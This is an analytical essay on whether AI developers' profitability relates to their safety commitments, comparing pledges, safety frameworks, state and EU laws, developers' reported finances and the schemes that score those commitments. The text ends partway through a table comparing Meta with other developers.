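# How firm profitability relates to published AI safety commitments

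## The claim, and the commitments it is about

A safety commitment is a public statement by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer that it will take or avoid some action to reduce harm from its systems. Since 2023 the leading developers have made many such commitments, some jointly at a government's invitation and others alone in policy documents on their own websites. Their commitments differ, and one explanation is that developers that earn less make more visible commitments because they need the approval of investors, regulators, staff and customers more than profitable firms do.

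The comparison is mainly between standalone AI developers and developers that belong to larger, profitable groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French firm Mistral are standalone developers. Their whole business is building and selling AI models, and investors cover what sales do not. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon develop models within groups that earn large profits from other businesses, such as advertising, software or retail. Whether a standalone developer makes a loss in a given year depends partly on accounting, but the difference in funding is clear enough to start from.

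The claim can mean three things. The weakest version is that loss-making developers promise more. This concerns visibility, which is how much a firm has publicly promised and how easily outsiders can see it. A stronger version is that their promises are stricter. This concerns stringency, which is how far a commitment would restrict the firm if the firm kept it. The strongest version is that they behave more safely, which can be tested only against a record of their conduct.

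Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. For example, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, as Computer Weekly noted in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Counting promises would have given all four companies the same score.

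### The White House pledges of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden convened seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to announce eight voluntary commitments. The full list stands in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive copy of the White House fact sheet. The companies promised to:

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts;
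- share information about risks with one another, with governments and with researchers;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model;
- help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways of marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks;
- report publicly what their systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate;
- give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and loss of privacy;
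- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" in its announcement that day, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the 16th signatory in July 2024.

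These pledges differ a good deal in how much they require of a company. A promise to work on cancer and climate change hardly restricts a company that hopes to sell AI to hospitals and energy firms. Reporting what a model can do is also a light requirement. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that all 16 signatories did it and that market forces reward it anyway. Guarding model weights is expensive for a company that trains large models, but several signatories largely do not develop models.

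The pledges were also narrow in scope. In July 2023, the seven companies' pledges covered only models more powerful overall than any then released, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A firm well behind the leaders could have signed them and had no obligations under them until it built a more powerful model than the leaders had. In September, the White House changed the threshold to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

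Wang and colleagues found that the White House had created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did or inform the public about it, and that the wording of the pledges was often too vague to show what would count as compliance. They cite the promise to empower "trust and safety teams", which a company could interpret in almost any way it liked. The companies said they would keep the pledges until regulation covering the same issues came into force, and the pledges remained in place after the next administration rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

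The first seven signatories were four profitable companies and three standalone ones, and they all signed the same text on the same day. This complicates the claim about profits. If finances shape safety commitments, the effect has to appear in a more detailed measure than whether a company signed.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea secured a more demanding pledge on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies agreed to it, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They included all seven companies that made the first White House pledges.

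The other nine were Cohere, IBM, Mistral, xAI, the South Korean firms Naver and Samsung Electronics, the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies signed later. An update of 7 February 2025 to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added names to the list.

The Seoul commitments include a condition for stopping, which the White House pledges lacked. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company could reduce them, and to explain how it would stay below those thresholds. In the extreme case, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agreed to publish a safety framework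 covering all this before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

On paper, that pledge is much stricter, but its force depends on what each company then wrote. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It may withhold sensitive commercial information, and it may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly.

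### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is a survey by METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced models. It lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR (2025) mentioned similar documents from IBM and Samsung in an earlier edition but did not count them, so the total depends on the definition. Mistral, which signed at Seoul, is not among the twelve.

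Most developers' frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that can act or do AI research on their own. The core of each framework is usually a set of "if-then" commitments of the form "if a model can do X, the company will do Y." The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these as responses that a company fixes in advance for when a model reaches a given capability level.

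Under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI tests whether a model can give a person with only basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. If it can, OpenAI classes the model as "High" in that field and promises not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI promises to halt further development at that level until its safeguards and security controls meet a higher standard.

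Developers have acted on commitments of this kind. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with stronger protections because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons. This evidence comes from the companies' own reports, and there is no standard external audit to check it against. Anthropic and OpenAI are standalone developers, while Google DeepMind belongs to a profitable group.

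A company can publish a framework without making it strict. Meta wrote that it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. Amazon promised to withhold public deployment until appropriate safeguards were in place, but METR found no condition for halting development in Amazon's framework. Both companies are highly profitable and have published frameworks, but the frameworks differ in stringency. Of the twelve frameworks, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight.

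METR studied three frameworks in August 2024 and nine more in its March 2025 edition, just after the Seoul deadline. That deadline, which the companies had agreed with two governments, probably explains much of the increase, regardless of how profitable the companies were.

### When promises became legal duties

Outsiders can learn something about a firm from a voluntary promise because the firm could have stayed silent. When a law requires every comparable firm to publish its safety commitments, the fact that a firm has published them reveals little about it. Several jurisdictions now have such laws.

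| Law | Developers under a duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for the most powerful | 2 August 2025 |
| California S.B. 53 | Developers of very large models with annual revenue of at least $500 million | 1 January 2026 (but see below) |
| New York RAISE Act | Same criteria as California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Developers of the most powerful models | Approved by June 2026; start date unconfirmed |

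The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models, those trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act states these duties broadly. A Code of Practice supplies the detail, including a safety framework, but developers can choose whether to sign it. Bengio and colleagues list Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the signatories as of December 2025, but not Meta.

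California's governor signed S.B. 53 in September 2025. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, the law covers models above 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the European figure, and only if the developer had revenue of at least $500 million in the preceding year. CSIS gives the start date as January 2027, but a California statute signed in September ordinarily takes effect on the following 1 January, which would be 2026.

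New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its final version has the same size and revenue criteria. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the legal news service Mondaq. Illinois's S.B. 315 also requires developers to undergo third-party evaluation, which legislators in California and New York had considered and dropped.

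The $500 million threshold is based on revenue, not profit. A developer with large sales and even larger losses has the same duty to publish a framework as a profitable company, while a small loss-making developer can choose whether to make commitments. A framework published in 2026 by one of the biggest standalone companies is therefore poor evidence that a lack of profit made it seek approval.

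The twelve frameworks in METR's survey are better evidence, since their first versions predate all of these starting dates. But the companies knew about the law when they wrote them. European legislators had adopted the AI Act before most of the twelve published anything. CSIS says that governments and companies shaped each other's rules, and that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. A company that published early may have wanted to influence the coming rules as much as to reassure its investors.

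The stringency of a developer's commitments remains informative after the law takes effect. California requires large developers to describe their thresholds but lets them decide where to set them. Because developers must then comply with what they have written, they also have a new reason to write less.

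## What profitability means for an AI developer

A company's accounts contain several figures that could count as its profit or loss, and for the same AI developer one can be positive while another is deeply negative. Five measures matter for comparing developers:

- The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, such as computing, research and salaries. It leaves out financing and revaluation.
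- The net result also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of financial contracts.
- The adjusted operating margin is the operating result as a percentage of revenue, after the company has removed some costs from the calculation. Companies often remove staff pay in the form of shares, but each chooses its own list, so two firms' adjusted margins may not measure the same thing.
- Cash flow is the money that came in over a period minus the money that went out. Free cash flow also subtracts spending on long-lived assets such as data centres.
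- Cash reserves are the cash and easily sold investments that a firm holds on a given date.

The operating result is the best basis for calling a developer loss-making, because it covers the business itself. By this measure, a developer is loss-making if its operating costs exceed its revenue over the period compared. The net result is a poor substitute, as Anthropic's accounts show most clearly.

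### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file in the United States before it sells shares to the public. According to The Indian Express, the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and a net loss of $80.7 billion, almost five times its revenue.

However, $72.4 billion of that loss came mainly from the revaluation of convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. Anthropic had raised billions of dollars this way from backers such as Amazon and Google. The notes count as debt until they convert, and their value rises with the value of the company (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). Suppose an investor lends $100 in return for shares that later become worth $300. The company then records a debt of $300 and a loss of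 $200, although it has paid out no money. Anthropic's net loss was so large because investors had come to value the company much more highly, which also made it easier to raise money.

The operating loss for the same six months was $693 million, or about 4% of revenue. The adjusted operating margin was positive, at about 10%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Cash flow was also positive, at $3.9 billion, according to the newsletter thezvi.

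A firm can make an operating loss and still take in more cash than it spends, because paying staff in shares is a cost that uses no cash, and some customers may pay in advance. Anthropic also earned more than $1 billion in interest on its reserves in those six months, which was more than its operating loss.

The choice of period also matters. Anthropic added third-quarter figures in an amended prospectus on 2 November. The table combines the results in The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* with the margins in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*.

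| Anthropic in 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | $11.56 billion | +$974 million | 19% | −$66.3 billion |
| July to September | $16.96 billion | −$567 million | 15% | −$23.3 billion |

Subtracting the second-quarter result from the half-year result gives an operating loss of about $1.7 billion for the first quarter. Anthropic lost money from January to March, made a profit from April to June and lost money again from July to September. Its need for outside approval is very unlikely to have disappeared in April and returned in July, so a comparison over a full year or longer makes more sense.

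Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity secured on short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones. It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. That charge probably explains most of the gap between the operating loss and the adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion. Before the amended filing, thezvi had cited a Bloomberg report that put the quarter's adjusted margin at 11%. The filed figure was 15%, so leaked margins can be off by several points.

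These figures support opposite descriptions of Anthropic, each correct by the measure it uses. Thezvi calls the company profitable, citing its second-quarter operating income, adjusted net income and cash flow. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic still spends more on running its business than it earns from customers.

In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic made an operating loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $2.5 billion, spending about three dollars for each dollar it earned. In the same months of 2026, its operating loss was $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. But its net losses grew from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $41.9 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, and reached $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A researcher who used net results would conclude that Anthropic's finances were rapidly getting worse, even though its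 revenue had come close to covering its operating costs.

### OpenAI's leaked accounts

OpenAI had not published accounts by mid-November 2026. The best annual figures come from audited documents that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports an operating loss of $8.78 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024, and of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025.

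The same documents also show a net loss of $60.35 billion for 2025. This includes $41.55 billion from revaluing investors' convertible interests and similar contracts in the year OpenAI became a for-profit company. OpenAI assigned part of the net loss to other holders of stakes in its business, leaving $38.53 billion attributable to OpenAI itself.

In the headline, Zitron compares that last figure with its 2024 equivalent, $5.09 billion, and reports a nearly eightfold increase. The operating loss grew by a factor of 2.4, more slowly than revenue, so OpenAI's operating loss per dollar of revenue fell from $2.37 to $1.60.

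In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI made an operating loss of $9.3 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, an article about leaked documents. Its costs included at least $2.3 billion of pay in shares. Excluding that pay, the loss is about $7 billion, or 122% of revenue, which matches the adjusted margin of −122% in The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*. The net loss was $21.3 billion, but OpenAI used only $3.7 billion in cash.

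OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter. Its adjusted loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion, but revenue grew faster, so the adjusted margin improved from −150% to −109%. Dina (2026) reports these figures in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, from documents seen by the Wall Street Journal.

OpenAI's operating margin of −109% and Anthropic's 15% for the same quarter are not strictly comparable, because the two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a partner sells $100 of access to a model and keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives revenue of $100 and a cost of $20, while OpenAI's method for those sales gives revenue of $80. The operating result in dollars is the same either way, but the margin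 changes. This effect is far too small to explain the gap between the two companies, but it could account for a difference of a few points between two developers.

### xAI and Mistral

xAI, which develops the Grok models, is now part of SpaceX. SpaceX bought it earlier in 2026 and publishes a result for the segment that contains it. The segment made an operating loss of $1.3 billion in the second quarter and a profit of $431 million in the third, according to onvista's *SpaceX schlägt Erwartungen und weist Milliarden-Gewinn aus* (2026).

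That profit is weak evidence of whether developing Grok is profitable, because the segment also contains the social media platform X and earns its AI revenue mainly by renting data-centre capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) describes this as closer to a cloud provider's business than an AI lab's. Some of Anthropic's computing costs are therefore income for the owner of a rival developer.

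For Mistral, only revenue figures and funding rounds are available. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Financial Times in 2026 that the company's annualised revenue was more than $400 million, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so for a growing company it exceeds actual revenue over the past year. OpenAI, for example, told investors that it ended September 2026 with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, although its revenue for the whole quarter was $10 billion.

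Mistral has since raised €3 billion from investors at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The €3 billion is several times the annual revenue Mensch gave, which suggests that Mistral depends heavily on outside money. Without a figure for Mistral's costs, outsiders can't confirm that it has an operating loss or say how large the loss is.

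### Developers inside larger groups

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division don't publish separate profit figures, so any comparison has to use the parent company's profit. That figure reasonably indicates how much money the division could draw on, but not whether the division covers its costs. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, could still report a large profit from advertising even if Google DeepMind spent far more than its models brought in.

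The parents' net profits also depend on the standalone developers, which they partly own. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet's profit included $10.7 billion of net gains on shareholdings, partly from its stake in Anthropic, according to unnamed sources cited in NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic stake in the same quarter. Microsoft, which held 27% of OpenAI, reduced its net income by $3.1 billion to account for OpenAI's losses.

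When Anthropic's valuation rises, Anthropic records a loss on its convertible notes, while Amazon and Alphabet record gains on their stakes in it. The standalone developer then looks poorer and the large groups look richer, although no company's business has changed. Comparing net results would therefore exaggerate the contrast in profitability on which the claim about safety commitments relies. The parent company's operating result is safer to use because it excludes gains on shareholdings.

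A standalone developer has to persuade outside investors to pay for its next model, while a division has to persuade its parent company's executives. The division therefore has one less reason to make public promises, but the parent still answers to regulators, staff and customers. Even profitable parents cannot always pay for AI out of their own income. In October 2026, for example, Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from a sale of new shares.

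An AI developer can change owners after making a safety commitment, and the new owner's financial accounts may then seem to explain a decision made before the sale. xAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 as an independent company, almost two years before SpaceX bought it, so SpaceX's profit in 2026 has no bearing on that decision.

### Losses and dependence on outside money

The idea that unprofitable firms make safety commitments to win approval assumes that they need something from the people they want to impress. From investors, they need future funding. The best measure of this need is therefore free cash flow, together with how long a firm's reserves would last and what it has already agreed to pay. A past operating loss is only a rough substitute for these measures.

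A rival explanation is based on slack resources, the money and staff a firm has beyond what it needs to keep operating. A researcher testing it needs to know how much cash a firm would have left after meeting its near-term obligations.

On these measures, Anthropic does not look like a struggling company. On 30 September 2026 it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, about 100 times its operating loss for the first nine months of the year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion over its lifetime and still held $131.7 billion, so it had used less than $10 billion net. Anthropic was loss-making by the definition above, but it could have sustained that rate of operating loss for decades without raising more money from investors.

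Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 in an offering that raised $81.3 billion. It also sold $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its filing had also allowed existing shareholders to sell shares, so part of the $81.3 billion may have gone to them.

Anthropic raised so much because of its spending plans. It had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, or almost seven times its reserves. About $69.8 billion of that falls due within twelve months, roughly what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. It could pay that from its reserves alone and have $62 billion left. But about $447.5 billion falls due before the end of 2030, and the company can pay that only if revenue keeps growing quickly or investors and lenders provide more money.

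Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX's AI subsidiary are worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel them with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027. Anthropic owes most of its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* cites the analyst Jay Goldberg, who expects the company to return to profit for a quarter or two at most before it loses money again.

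Anthropic was therefore under no immediate financial pressure in late 2026, but its expansion still gave it a reason to keep investors' goodwill. Public shareholders cannot outvote the seven co-founders, who control 50.1% of the votes, but investors can refuse to buy new shares or lend. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei said he hoped the company would earn an investment-grade credit rating and be able to borrow (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

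SpaceX had a better operating result than Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 but probably needed new money sooner. It made an operating profit of $2.8 billion, but its free cash flow was −$10.0 billion because it spent $19.6 billion on equipment and facilities, most of it for AI. It had $51.0 billion of net cash, and the investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown estimated in *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* that SpaceX would need to raise more within six months.

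OpenAI had large losses but was not short of cash. After the first quarter of 2026 it had more than $73 billion in cash and securities, enough for about five years at the rate it used cash that quarter, though its adjusted losses have grown since. Its total assets at the end of 2025 were just over $50 billion, so most of the $73 billion must have been new money from outside. A successful funding round can sharply reduce a developer's dependence on investors within a few months, even as its losses grow.

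The date of the financial figures matters because most of the safety frameworks that outsiders can compare are from 2023 to 2025, and Anthropic's reserves in late 2026 cannot explain a promise it made three years earlier. OpenAI spent more than three dollars for every dollar it earned in 2024, and Anthropic spent about three for most of 2025. For that period it is safe to call both companies loss-making and dependent on investors. In 2026 OpenAI was still losing money, but whether Anthropic was depends on the measure and the quarter.

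The figures in the table below also differ in reliability. Anthropic and SpaceX published theirs under US securities law, which requires an outside audit of annual accounts but not of quarterly ones. OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from leaked audited accounts, while its quarterly figures for 2026 are leaked and unaudited.

| Developer | Measure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Operating loss of $5.2 billion | January to September 2025 | Company filing, in The Tribune |
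| Anthropic | Operating loss of $1.3 billion | January to September 2026 | Company filing, in The Tribune |
| Anthropic | Reserves of $131.8 billion | 30 September 2026 | Company filing, in The Tech Portal |
| OpenAI | Operating loss of $8.78 billion | 2024 | Audited, leaked to Zitron |
| OpenAI | Operating loss of $20.92 billion | 2025 | Audited, leaked to Zitron |
| OpenAI | Adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion | July to September 2026 | Leaked, in Dina |
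| xAI (SpaceX's AI segment) | Operating profit of $431 million | July to September 2026 | Company results, in onvista |
| Mistral | Annualised revenue above $400 million; no profit figure | 2026 | Chief executive, in The Decoder |
| Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division | No separate profit; the parent's stands in | All periods | None |

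## How safety commitments are measured

Safety commitments have no common unit or shared reporting rules, as profits do, so each group that scores AI developers chooses its own companies, evidence and scale. Some count signed pledges and published documents. Others score the text of safety frameworks, compare what companies disclose about their behaviour with what they promised, or ask experts for grades. A developer can do well on one measure and badly on another, because some mostly measure how visible its commitments are, while others come closer to measuring how strict they are or how the company behaves.

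### Counting signatures and documents

The simplest measures are whether a company signed a pledge and whether it then published what it had promised. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, which required a safety framework, and METR counted published frameworks from twelve of them by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR did not count the documents of the remaining two signatories, IBM and Samsung.

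A count of published commitments measures how visible those commitments are. It also measures one small part of a firm's conduct, because the firm pledged to publish. However, a vague statement counts as much as a detailed policy.

METR went a step further and checked each framework for nine common elements. The number of frameworks that contain each one is in brackets:

- capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk (9);
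- security for model weights (11);
- safeguards on how people can use a deployed model (12);
- conditions for halting deployment (9);
- conditions for halting development (8);
- tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities (7);
- a timetable for testing (9);
- internal or external oversight (12);
- a procedure for updating the framework (12).

In METR's entries, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 have all nine elements. Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and Nvidia five each, and Cohere four. These totals come from adding up the entries, as METR does not rank the companies.

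The totals partly reflect stringency, since the two halting conditions would restrict a company directly, but only to a limited extent, because an element counts as present however little it covers. G42 and Google DeepMind both score nine out of nine, although G42's framework covers two threats, biological weapons and cyberattacks, while Google DeepMind's also covers manipulation, automated AI research and models that pursue their own goals. All twelve companies get credit for oversight because stating an intention to have some is enough. When Stelling and colleagues scored the same companies' frameworks on internal audit, seven of the twelve got zero.

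The totals also go out of date. They describe the frameworks of December 2025, and expert reviewers have since found that four leading developers weakened earlier promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### Scoring the text of a framework

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each of which counts for a quarter of the overall score. Each criterion has a weight within its dimension.

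| Dimension | What a framework should contain | Median | Highest score | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, a search for unknown ones, and accounts of how harm could come about | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | The amount of risk the company will accept, and measurable thresholds | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards on deployment, and monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
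| Risk governance | Who decides, who audits, and what the company discloses | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks. A framework that does not mention the subject scores 0% on that criterion, one that partially addresses it scores 25%, and one that covers it exceptionally well scores 100%. Definite promises, such as "we will", score higher than discretionary ones, such as "we may consider".

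Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The absolute scores mean little by themselves, because the researchers deliberately chose a standard that other industries took decades to reach. The gaps between companies and the criteria on which every company did badly are more informative. No framework scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and none reached 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept.

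The study also estimates the score of a company that copied the best practice any of the twelve had shown on each criterion. This score is 51% in the abstract and 54% in the results section. The difference comes from risk analysis and evaluation, where the combined best practice scores 28% in the executive summary and 39% in the results. The higher figure is probably right, because 28% is OpenAI's own score in that dimension and could be the combined figure only if no other company had beaten OpenAI on any criterion there. Either way, a company could almost triple the median score using only promises that competitors have already made.

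This measure comes closer to measuring stringency than the others in use. Its main weakness is that the researchers scored whether a framework describes a process and in how much detail, not whether the process was strict enough. A company can earn points for a threshold set so high that no model ever reaches it. Meta may be an example. It scored 27% on risk analysis and evaluation, second only to OpenAI, but the expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) thought that the point at which its framework requires safeguards was "set too high".

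Because the dimensions are weighted equally, half of the overall score comes from how well a company describes risks and how it organises its decisions. The other half comes from the thresholds and safeguards that would most directly restrict the company. Averaging only thresholds and safeguards puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, at 33% to 31%, and moves G42 from third place to fifth. A researcher who wants to compare stringency should look at these two dimensions separately.

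### Scoring disclosed behaviour

Wang and colleagues compared what companies had promised the White House with what they said they had done. They used the wording of the eight pledges to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which they applied to all 16 signatories. They considered only what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company got one point for each indicator its documents showed it had met, and zero if they did not show this or if the researchers found no documents.

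The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, lowest at 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. The company scores rule out the higher figure. Three companies got two of the three available points and none got more, so even if the other two that scored above zero had also got two points, the average would have been only 21%. If those two got one point each, the average would be 17%.

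The overall score is the share of the 30 indicators that a company satisfies, so a pledge with more indicators counts for more. Public reporting has seven indicators, while protecting model weights and helping with society's greatest challenges have three each. A company can therefore make up for weak security in its overall score with programmes on climate change and AI education.

Companies could earn some points without changing their behaviour. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, but several of them make no models that produce either. Every company got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

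The scores were meant to measure companies' conduct, but they cover only conduct that companies chose to publicise. This is a serious problem for testing whether less profitable developers commit to more. A loss-making company that wants approval has a reason to publish more of what it does, which would raise its score even if it behaved exactly like a more profitable company that published less. This bias favours the claim, so a high score for a loss-making developer is weak evidence that it behaves more safely.

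A comparison with METR's list shows that companies can promise a safety measure without showing that they have carried it out. Eleven of the twelve frameworks on the list promise security for model weights, including those of Meta, Cohere and Nvidia, but Wang and colleagues gave all three companies zero on that subject. The difference is partly due to timing, because METR first covered these three frameworks in March 2025, after the cut-off for Wang and colleagues' study.

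### Expert grades

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. Twice a year it asks a panel of experts to grade leading developers. The fourth edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains. The domains correspond roughly to the three quantities as follows.

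| Domain | Indicators | Main subjects | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests the company ran, or let outsiders run, on its current models | Conduct |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, incidents, privacy, military use | Conduct |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | The text of the framework, under SaferAI's four dimensions | Stringency |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling much more capable systems | Visibility and conduct |
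| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and treatment of whistleblowers | Stringency and conduct |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published specifications, pledges signed, positions on regulation | Visibility |

The institute's staff gathered company documents, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a survey of 35 questions about matters that firms seldom disclose, such as whistleblowing policies and financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

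Seven experts then graded the evidence, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. Grades run from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero), and reviewers graded companies against a fixed standard rather than against each other. A company's domain score is the average of its reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

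Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and Meta (1.32) got a D+. Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) each got a D-. The panel gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

The numerical scores are more useful than the letters. The main table gives OpenAI a C, but a sentence elsewhere in the index gives it a C+. The institute seems to round scores down to the nearest grade, and a C+ starts at 2.3, so the C is consistent with the other results. OpenAI missed the higher grade by 0.02. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them had graded OpenAI a full letter higher, its domain score would have risen by 0.25 and its overall score by 0.04, enough for a C+.

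The panel could consider lawsuits, incidents and investigative journalism, so its grades reflect conduct better than scores based only on company documents. But the overall grade mixes all three quantities, because signing many pledges raises a company's grade in one domain and harm from its products lowers it in another. The separate domain grades are more useful for testing the claim about profits. For example, a researcher could check whether loss-making developers lead by more in information sharing than in current harms.

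### Meta on all four measures

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta appear in all four sets of results. Meta's position among them depends heavily on the measure.

| Measure | Evidence up to | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
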